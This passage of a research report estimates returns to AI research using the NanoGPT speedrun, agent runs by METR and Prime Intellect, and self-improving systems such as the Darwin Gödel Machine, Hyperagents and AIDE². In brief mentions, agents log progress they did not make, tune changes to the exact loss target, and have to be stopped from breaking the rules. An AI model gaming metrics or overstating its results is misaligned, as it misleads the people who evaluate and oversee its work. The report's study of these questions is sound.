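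The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips), the training text and the loss that the finished model has to reach, which is 3.28 on text it hasn't seen. The loss measures how badly the model predicts what comes next. Contributors can change the network's architecture, the low-level code and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the network's weights during training. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2.

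### Two years of records

The program took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, according to METR. That is almost five doublings of speed.

METR also sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries sped up the program by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by a further factor of 3.0, and new inventions by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The early speedrunners were mostly catching up with published research, and the speedrun's history doesn't include the effort that went into that research.

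The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so some discoveries made at this scale do transfer. But METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion, and tricks that work only on small models would inflate an estimate of r for frontier AI.

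*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. Research could have become more productive, or people could have just done more of it. Telling which requires knowing how much work went into each record.

### The price of a one percent gain

In July 2026, METR published an estimate of that work. Two of the most prolific contributors described the effort behind six of their records, which took between 5 and 40 hours each. The six records took 142 hours in total and brought gains of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

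METR then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours spent on each record from the code changes and the contributors' discussions. Its estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58. The result was about 16 hours for each 1% gain since early 2025. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The same method gives about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, for all 82 records up to April 2026.

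These two figures give a quick estimate of r. Another $2,500 of labour would add 1% to the $250,000 total and make the program about 1% faster, so r is about 1. An error in the wage, or one that changed the hours for every record by the same proportion, would not affect this result because it would change the total and the cost of a 1% gain by the same proportion.

The result depends on the starting stock. METR's total covers only the labour on the speedrun's own records. It excludes the published research that the speedrunners used and spending on GPUs, which was only $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records. It also excludes general thinking and discussion, which one contributor estimated at about 500 hours, almost a third of METR's total for everyone.

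The table shows how r changes when the count includes hypothetical amounts of outside research. It starts at record 19, in January 2025, when speedrunners had put in about $50,000 of labour. By April 2026 the training time had fallen by a further 57%, which is 1.22 doublings of speed.

| Research counted | Total at record 19 | Total in April 2026 | r in April 2026 | Average r since record 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
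| Speedrun labour only | $50,000 | $250,000 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| With $250,000 of outside research | $300,000 | $500,000 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| With $1 million of outside research | $1.05 million | $1.25 million | 5.0 | 4.8 |

If only speedrun labour is counted, r averages 0.52 and rises to 1.0 by the end. It rises because a 1% gain cost about $2,500 throughout, which was 5% of cumulative labour at record 19 but 1% by April 2026. If r had been constant, as the Jones model assumes, the cost of a 1% gain would have risen fivefold, in proportion to cumulative labour.

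METR found no such rise in price while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Taken literally, this means that β is about 0, so further progress does not get harder and r has no upper limit. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. A large starting stock of research would also explain the steady price, without β being near 0. With $1 million of outside research included, the total grew by only 19% after record 19, so the price should have risen by the same proportion, and these data are far too rough to show a rise that small.

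The estimates may even be too rough to establish that the price was steady. Claude's estimates for the six records agreed only weakly with what the contributors remembered. Claude also estimated hours only for records, so the total omits work on ideas that never led to one, which may have taken up much of early 2025. The price was clearly different in the speedrun's first months. Before record 19, a 1% gain cost about $200, mainly because borrowing a technique took about two hours per 1% gain, while inventing one took roughly eight times as long.

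METR's figures therefore reasonably support an r of 1 only if we count research from the start of the speedrun. The $2,500 price, which METR used to compare people with agents, depends less on where the count starts.

### The expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do, as in METR's apple-picking model. If an agent outperformed people at every budget, it would have no expenditure horizon, and experimenters could instead measure its returns directly, as they do for people.

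To measure horizons on the speedrun, METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each. The models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. The budget covered the chips and the model calls, and in most runs experiments used 70% to 90% of it.

The agents logged more progress than they had made, because training times vary slightly between runs and some apparent records were luck. METR did at least 40 reruns of each version that had appeared to set a record. The reruns showed no gains for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which put their horizons at $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

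Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, and its final program was about 1.5% faster than the starting one. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and its final program was about 1% faster. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

The same figures give an r for the agents. A $10,000 run adds 4% to the $250,000 of earlier human labour, so a gain of 1.5% implies an r of about 0.4 and a gain of 1% implies about 0.25. As with other runs that level off, the estimate depends on the stopping point. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% when it reached its horizon at $3,300, so its r up to that point matched the human value of 1. The remaining $6,700 added only about 0.2%.

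Counting only labour would make the agents look much better, but it would leave out the cost of experiments, their most important input. If model calls were 10% to 30% of the cost of the Opus 4.8 run, they came to between $1,000 and $3,000, and r would be between 1.2 and 3.7. The agents relied on experiments far more than people did. Most contributors tried out their ideas on a single chip, and one of the two METR interviewed said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. METR thinks its scaffold encouraged wasteful experiments and that a better one would cut costs, though probably without raising the largest gain the agents could reach.

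The horizons are sensitive to how much people spend to get a 1% gain. If that gain cost $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The measured speedups don't depend on this cost, so they are more reliable.

Not all of the real gains were useful. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept, and those changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the model had found by studying the timing of individual training steps. He rejected changes that worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before the end of training. He also described most of the agents' work as adjusting settings, which is less likely to help with other models.

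Starting from record 78 was a compromise. METR had first tried record 12, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the program and said it would apply improvements from later records. None of the models METR tested showed knowledge of records after 78. However, agents had already contributed to the program by record 78, so some of the improvements that agents find easily were probably gone. METR also couldn't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the speedrun, which would raise an agent's early gains and make its returns look higher than they would be on a new problem.

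### Longer runs with newer models

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for them, ran a larger experiment on a different track of the speedrun. Contributors on this track can change only the optimizer and related settings, and compete to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps. Steps are a slightly worse measure of efficiency than time, because a complicated optimizer can reduce the number of steps but make each one slower.

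Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) covers 153 runs of 18 models. Each run used eight H200 chips and had no internet access. The agents began with a well-tuned program that needed 3,290 training steps, while the best human submission needed 2,600. A program counted as a new best only if it passed a test averaged over eight training runs, which would happen by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts.

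Fable 5 came closest to the human record, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days and closing 82% of the gap. The table gives results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* and an elasticity calculated from them, which is the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of the run's own time after the first day.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Elasticity after day one |
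| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 0.05 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 (better of two scaffolds) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 0.05 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 0.02 |

For Fable 5, the drop from 3,010 steps to 2,726 is 0.14 doublings of efficiency, while the increase from 1 day to 8.7 days is 3.1 doublings of time. The elasticity, r, is therefore 0.05, about a twentieth of the human estimate from METR's figures. Much of the difference arises because METR's human total counts effort since the first record, while the run's total leaves out the research behind the starting program. If that research was worth 73 days of Fable 5's work, the extra 7.7 days increased total effort by only about 10%, and r is 1. If it was worth 20 days, r is 0.3.

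The rest of the difference is a real slowdown in Fable 5's progress. It saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. If each 1% gain took a constant amount of effort, as METR found for people, 8.7 times the effort would have brought 8.7 times the percentage gain, ignoring compounding. Fable 5's gain only doubled. No reasonable starting stock of research explains this, since the Jones equation fits both of Fable 5's results only if all earlier research was equivalent to about five hours of the agent's work.

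The apple-picking model is a better explanation, since no agent had worked on this starting program before the run. Fable 5 would then have used up many of the easy improvements on the first day. Prime Intellect reports that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method and that all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. In this respect the runs are closer to the speedrun's early months, when people borrowed existing methods, than to the later period, when they invented new ones.

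Chance had little effect on the comparison. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about 24 hours, so the first-day results are better than a typical run's. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at that point. If Fable 5's first-day result had been 54 steps worse, its elasticity would still have been only 0.05. Counting the time spent on two abandoned runs would raise the elasticity to about 0.08.

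The newer models did much better than those METR had tested. On its first day, Opus 5 saved 245 steps, more than twice as many as Opus 4.8. The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one noisy result or a bug they had introduced, while the best ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after changing the program. Late in its run, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that had each made results worse on their own, and one retest saved 31 steps.

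Newer models don't account for all of the difference from METR's results, however. Both experiments included Opus 4.8, which improved efficiency by 9% in Prime Intellect's and 1.5% in METR's. The tracks had different rules, and METR's agents started from a program that people had already improved 78 times. GPT-5.5, also in both experiments, gained less than 2% each time. A single number for "agent returns" would hide this dependence on the model and the starting point.

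Blocking the internet also didn't remove what the models had learned in training. Many of the methods behind the human record were public by May 2026, and the models' training data ended at different times. Later training data could have included more of these methods, which would make a model's progress look more like original research than it was.

### Agents working with people

Agents and people have often improved the speedrun together. METR found four records set by early 2026 that credit both an AI system and a human contributor. One of these systems, described in *Aster* (2026), took eight iterations to cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by improving how the program used memory. Another, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. In June 2026, a system from the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7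 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026).

These gains of 1% to 3% are similar in size to many human contributions, but they can't be used to estimate returns. For the four earlier records, METR could not find out how much compute the systems had used, how many attempts had failed or how much people had guided them.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much human input a nominally autonomous project can contain. Over two weeks in May, agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used about 14,000 H200 hours on the optimizer track. The better agent reached 2,930 steps, ahead of a human record of 2,990. But the agents could read the solutions people were submitting at the time, and their best programs relied heavily on them. When Prime Intellect told the agents to use only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline. The staff also intervened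 about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but sometimes to restart them or stop them from breaking the rules. Dividing the gain by chip hours alone would credit the agents with research that other people had done.

Three months later, Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps with about 1,670 hours of H200 time and no access to new human submissions. It was a stronger model, and the human solutions from May may have been in its training data, so the two experiments don't show how much access to new human submissions helps.

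METR's study also did not test people and agents working together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…*, a news report on the study, calls this perhaps the study's biggest limitation, since researchers normally use AI as a tool. A person who knew when to use an agent could let it make the cheap improvements, then take over when its returns fell below their own. METR expects such a pair to outperform either alone if people choose well, but it also cites an earlier study in which people did worse with AI than without it. Measuring the combined returns would require giving agents to some speedrunners and not others, then comparing how much each group spent for the same gain.

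## Whether an improved agent makes further improvements faster

In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, Fable 5 kept finding savings for more than a week without getting any better at research, because neither its model nor its scaffold changed. In a self-improvement run, the agent making the changes may also get better at making them. The score alone can't show whether it did, because the score can also rise when the agent stays the same. Good changes stay in the code, and each further attempt is another chance to find one. To find out whether an improved agent makes further improvements faster, experimenters have to compare different agents doing the same improvement work under the same conditions.

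Detecting feedback would not be enough to predict acceleration, because the remaining improvements also get harder to find. If a run makes its improver twice as productive, but the next gain of the same size takes three times as much work, that gain will take 1.5 times as long as the last one.

### How strong the feedback has to be

The simplest form of the Jones model assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles research effort, so growth accelerates whenever r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two links that researchers could measure. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort, which also includes human researchers and compute for experiments. Let q be the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and p the percentage by which total research effort rises when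 capability rises by 1%. The full effect of efficiency on the pace of further progress is then (1 − β) + λpq, and growth accelerates if this exceeds 1. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × p × q > 1

If pq is 1, the condition is r > 1, as before. If pq is 0.5, r has to exceed 2.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate each factor. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. With q at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, this gives the threshold mentioned earlier of about 15% more research effort per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

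They had almost no evidence on the actual effect. For comparison, they spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over 16 index points, which gives about 9% per point. This calculation assumes that AI gave engineers no benefit in early 2025, when studies had not found a clear one.

Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, which at 9% per point raises research effort by 48%. But effort would have to double to keep the growth rate steady. If λ were 1 and no other input grew, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

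This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, and the table shows the threshold each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
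| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. If it is right, a gain of 9% per point is enough. Faster growth in research effort would instead raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think this growth has probably risen well above threefold since companies began using coding agents heavily. At fivefold growth, with efficiency still tripling, the threshold would be 23%.

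The 9% figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be 2% to 4% per point. Both surveys also measure the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

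Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate p, which also gives low values. They treat greater capability as equivalent to having more AI researchers, so p is an exponent for the value of capability multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. In older data, this exponent is between 0.15 and 0.3. No company has published its share, but even with an exponent of 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for p to reach 0.15.

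These figures are averages, and the feedback may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the engineers' whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would be 17% per point, above the 15% threshold, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

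A controlled measurement of p would be more useful than any of these surveys. Self-improvement runs can provide something similar on a small scale, because experimenters can give an agent the same job before and after it improves.

### Runs with a fixed improver

Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main run, each parent edited its own code. In the comparison run, the original agent did all the editing, so later agents accumulated its changes but made none themselves. Both runs used the same search rules and number of attempts, and both used o1 to diagnose failures.

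| Benchmark | Original agent | Best agent, fixed improver | Best agent, self-editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20% | 39% | 50% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14% | 28% | 38% |

The fixed improver achieved 63% of the main run's gain on SWE-bench and 58% on Polyglot. So at most about 40% of the main run's gain came from using improved agents to make further improvements.

There is some evidence that the improver got better. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents in the main run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed improver. This is a direct sign of skill at self-modification, because agents lose the ability to edit code through botched edits. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 70 comparisons, but many of the agents had the same parents, so the evidence is weaker than that. Agents also edited themselves in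 the version without an archive, and their success rate was 32.5% too, so self-editing alone didn't raise the rate. It may have helped only in combination with an archive that let the best agents do more of the editing.

The difference in cost makes the SWE-bench gap harder to interpret. The main run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-improver run, and roughly $540 per working agent compared with $380. Zhang and colleagues found that gains under the fixed improver tapered off quickly, which suggests that more money would not have closed the gap, but they did not extend the run to check. They repeated only the main version on Polyglot, where its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If fixed-improver runs vary about as much, chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point difference on Polyglot.

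A newer experiment, *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), found a smaller effect. It started with a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent, which edited itself for ten generations using records of its earlier editing sessions, without seeing any benchmark results. Two lines of agents developed in parallel and shared these records. With GPT-5.6 models, the final pair solved an average of 76.2% of 120 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 74.6% for a pair edited only by the original agent. With DeepSeek models, the averages were 86.7% and 83.8%.

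These gaps amount to four and seven tasks out of 240 across both agents in each pair. One of the two GPT lines did slightly better with the fixed improver. Yang and colleagues conclude only that their results suggest that the evolving improver contributed, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

The changes these agents made show why a benchmark might miss part of the feedback. In the GPT run, the early generations added tools for replacing exact passages and viewing selected lines, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. From the seventh generation on, most changes involved reading and searching records of past sessions. These later changes could make the next round of self-modification easier without helping an agent fix a bug in someone else's project.

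In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at making further improvements, but this isn't always true. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement claims, notes that a self-modifying agent's own score can differ from the performance of its descendants. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, choosing by present score identified the right candidate for further improvement more than 55% of the time, against 25% for random choice. On general tasks, choosing by present score did worse than random choice. The assumption may therefore be reasonable for coding agents but wrong for others.

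Whether an improved agent makes further improvements faster also depends on the language model it runs on. In STOP, a 2024 system by Zelikman and colleagues, a program that improves other programs also rewrites itself. They tested each version of the improver on the same unseen tasks, with the same starting solutions. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An estimate of the feedback measured with one model may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

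### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 decides what to change, and no agent can alter that step. A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which decides what to change and can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The rules for choosing parents and testing new agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

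Letting the improver rewrite itself made little difference on coding. Over five runs of 80 iterations each, the median score on the 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14% to 34%, about as much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference was clearer on other tasks, such as writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. With a fixed improver, the test score rose from 0.060 to 0.213 in 100 iterations, and with an improver that could rewrite itself it rose to 0.372. The fixed improver achieved about half the gain, a slightly smaller share than in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

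To measure an improver separately from the agents it works on, Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M receives a task agent A and produces up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. M itself does not change. The experimenters choose the best new agent by its score on a set of validation tasks, then compare it with A on separate test tasks:

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of A

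If two improvers start with the same A, any difference in imp@k comes from the improvers or from chance.

Zhang and colleagues used this measure mainly in a transfer experiment. They took hyperagents that had evolved on the robot task and on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and gave them a task new to all of them, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 attempts. The experimenters also transferred the improver and the task agent separately to find out which part of a hyperagent mattered. The table gives medians over five runs.

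| Transferred to the new job | imp@50 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Evolved task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Evolved improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

This is strong evidence that the improver had become better at improving agents, because the evolved task agent contributed little and the original improver usually made no progress in 50 attempts. In another control, agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the two earlier jobs also had a median imp@50 of zero.

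Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general research habits that the improvers had acquired. The evolved programs recorded each version's score and kept notes on which changes had worked, why others might have failed and what to try next. In one note, an improver recorded that its latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of submissions, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version, and planned stricter rejection criteria.

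The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the starting agents scored zero only because their answers were in the wrong format. The underlying model may already have been able to grade many of the solutions. A single edit could correct the format, and the imp@50 of 0.630 includes any gain from that correction. An increase from zero also can't be expressed in doublings.

A test with a better starting point produced a much smaller gain. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred improver ProofAutoGrader, a grading program designed by people, and let it work for 200 iterations. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70% on the test tasks and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. They did not give the same program to the original improver, so it is unclear how much of this gain required the transferred improver.

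Another experiment tested whether the advantage would last. Evolved and original hyperagents worked on the grading job for 200 iterations, and this time all of them could keep rewriting their improvers. Those that started with the original improver nearly caught up, with a median final score of 0.610 compared with 0.640 for those that started with the evolved one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups may have been approaching the limit of what the model could do, since ProofAutoGrader scored only 0.670 on the same tasks.

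The evolved improver's advantage therefore looks more like a head start than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. At best, it saved 150 iterations on the new job, after up to 100 iterations of evolution on the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and its seven improvements

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with agents whose normal job is closer to AI research. Their system, AIDE², built at the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits a piece of code to raise a score until it has spent a fixed budget on model calls and running its solutions. In the outer loop, another research agent rewrites the inner agent's code.

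Each rewritten agent works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent scaffold engineering. It sees one score for its solutions while working, and the outer loop grades the agent on separate, hidden data. A rewritten agent replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. Because every agent has the same budget for each task, a higher grade can't come from a larger budget.

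One run lasted eight days and covered 100 agents, the original and 99 proposed rewrites. Seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, set a new best score, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final agent divided its attempts among five strategies and regularly tried a different strategy on its best solution. The original also put its entire history into most of its prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a typical run and left more of the budget for further attempts.

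Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests), performance rating | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests), percentile | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
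| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting), gain in skill | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| FML-Bench (research code), improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent beat the original on all four benchmarks by more than twice the standard error of the difference, so the run clearly produced a better research agent. Its lead over the human-designed agent was within the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. Most of the progress came by step 47, and after that only the ALE-Bench result clearly improved.

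None of this progress required feedback, because the same human-designed agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites. The agents it rewrote used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and never took over the outer loop. Each accepted version served only as the starting point for the next edit.

Seven successive improvements may sound like evidence that gains were compounding, but even a process with no trend sets new records. If 100 scores are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the chance that the nth is the highest so far is 1/n. The expected number of new records after the first score is therefore

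1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Srikanth and colleagues completed three full runs, with seven, two and four accepted rewrites, an average of 4.3. Under the no-trend assumption, about 11% of runs would have seven or more new records, and the chance of at least one such run among three is about 30%.

The assumption that proposals are independent draws is unrealistic for AIDE². Each proposal builds on the best agent so far, which can produce more records than independent draws would, and proposals too buggy to grade can't set records. But the calculation shows that counting accepted changes isn't enough to tell compounding gains from a long search.

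Some of the seven acceptances may also have been lucky. The seven raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each, while Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. An agent that receives a lucky grade becomes the new best and the base for all later edits. The results on the four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, since the outer loop did not use them to choose agents.

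### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues tested for feedback in a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test. They ran the outer loop with the best agent from the first 50 steps, which came from step 47. For comparison, they also ran it with the human-designed agent that had produced the step-47 agent. Both improvers began by rewriting the step-47 agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

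The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The evolved improver came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-designed one after about 40. But each improver had three runs, and the runs varied widely, so Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive for both speed and final grade.

The result is still informative because the evolved agent had outperformed the human-designed one on most of the research tasks it was tested on. On ALE-Bench, for example, it scored 1,713 against 1,511. If skill at research tasks carried over fully to improving research agents, the evolved agent would probably have shown a clear advantage in the ignition test. It showed no clear advantage, but the test was too small to rule one out.

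The final grades may be a poor measure of the improvers. The original eight-day run had ended at 0.778, almost the same as both averages. Gemini 3 Flash or the tasks may limit the grade to about this level, so that even a much better improver would end with about the same grade. The number of steps needed to reach a given grade would then be the better measure, and it could be converted directly into doublings of the improver's productivity. Measuring it precisely would take many more runs, which Srikanth and colleagues thought too expensive, particularly as they would also want to test every run's final agent on outside benchmarks.

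Even a confirmed doubling of speed might not be enough for acceleration. In the eight-day run, the fixed improver found five improvements in the first 50 steps and two in the remaining 49. These counts are too small to measure how quickly the work was getting harder. If they did reflect the increase in difficulty, an improver would have had to become about 2.5 times as productive between the two halves of the run to keep finding improvements at the same rate.

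## From better scaffolds to better AI systems

The AIDE² run rewrote a research agent's scaffold and left the language model inside it unchanged, as most self-improvement runs do. In takeoff models, A describes the whole AI system, much of which is the trained model. A better scaffold raises A only if it speeds up research on training methods, data or architecture and that research produces a better model. The scaffold also has to remain useful with the new model, or its benefit disappears when the company switches to it.

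A better scaffold can improve AI systems much less than it improves research agents. Under the spending weights that Cunningham and colleagues use, a scaffold that doubles the efficiency of a company's research agents adds only a tenth of a doubling to research effort if those agents take up 10% of the research budget. With an r of 1, training efficiency eventually gains the same tenth of a doubling. If the agents took up 50% of the budget, both gains would be half a doubling.

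### From coding tests to machine-learning research

Gains on one coding benchmark don't always carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run on Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%. The original agent scored 14.2% on Polyglot and the agent evolved there scored 30.7%, so nearly all of the gain carried over. But the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original. Polyglot's exercises are single-file, so the search may have favored tools for large projects only weakly.

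Scores can also understate how much of an improvement carries over to other tasks. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), ten rounds of scaffold changes raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. On SWE-bench, the final scaffold solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the starting scaffold, but used 12% fewer tokens. That is about 0.2 doublings of token efficiency, which a comparison of solve rates would miss.

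Research on AI models differs even more from these tests. AIDE² provides the best evidence that a run's improvements can carry over to such research, since its final agent beat the original on four research benchmarks that were not used in the run. But Srikanth and colleagues did not use that agent to build a better language model, and their benchmarks scored every solution automatically, which isn't possible in much of AI research. In case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot experiments and asked it to fix the research scaffold. It changed rules throughout the scaffold, gave too much weight to a single example, and left the main problems unfixed.

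### Evolved scaffolds with a different model

Several groups have replaced the model inside a finished scaffold. Zhang and colleagues did this with the best agent from their SWE-bench run. *Agentic Harness Engineering* and *MemoHarness* (2026) report similar tests on versions of Terminal-Bench.

| Run | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
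| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | GPT-5.4, used in the run | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| MemoHarness | GPT-5.3-Codex, used in the run | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| | GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the scaffold evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine run than the older model used in that run. It did no better than its predecessor with the original scaffold but 9.5 points better with the evolved one, so in this case improving either the scaffold or the model increased the benefit of improving the other. The original agent's crude editing tool may have hidden the newer model's advantage.

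A model's starting score is a poor guide to its gain. GLM-5 and GPT-4.1 both started at 50%, but GLM-5 gained 23 points and GPT-4.1 gained 4. *Agentic Harness Engineering* suggests that stronger models work out good procedures for themselves and so gain less from a scaffold. GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points, or two tasks out of 89, at reasoning settings other than the one used in the run. However, the run had fitted the scaffold's time and step limits to that setting, so unsuitable limits could explain the smaller gains.

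Other tests found less transfer. *VERSE* (2026) reports an average gain close to zero when ten scaffolds evolved with a small model were used with two other models. Fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as faulty quotation marks in shell commands, carried over, but fixes for the small model's own habits did not. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score by 3.8 points, but lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on one project where it had already been solving 84% of the tasks.

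The AIDE² results depended on the kind of task. Srikanth and colleagues tested three models in both the original and final agents, with a budget of $20 per run. On the algorithm contests of ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash reached a rating of 1,858 in the final agent, higher than the 1,796 that the more capable Fable 5 reached in the original agent. On the machine-learning contests of MLE-Bench, Fable 5 scored about the same in either agent. The original agent's prompts grew past the model's limit in 48 of its 300 runs, and avoiding this simple failure may account for part of the ALE-Bench gain.

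### Whether newer models make scaffolds redundant

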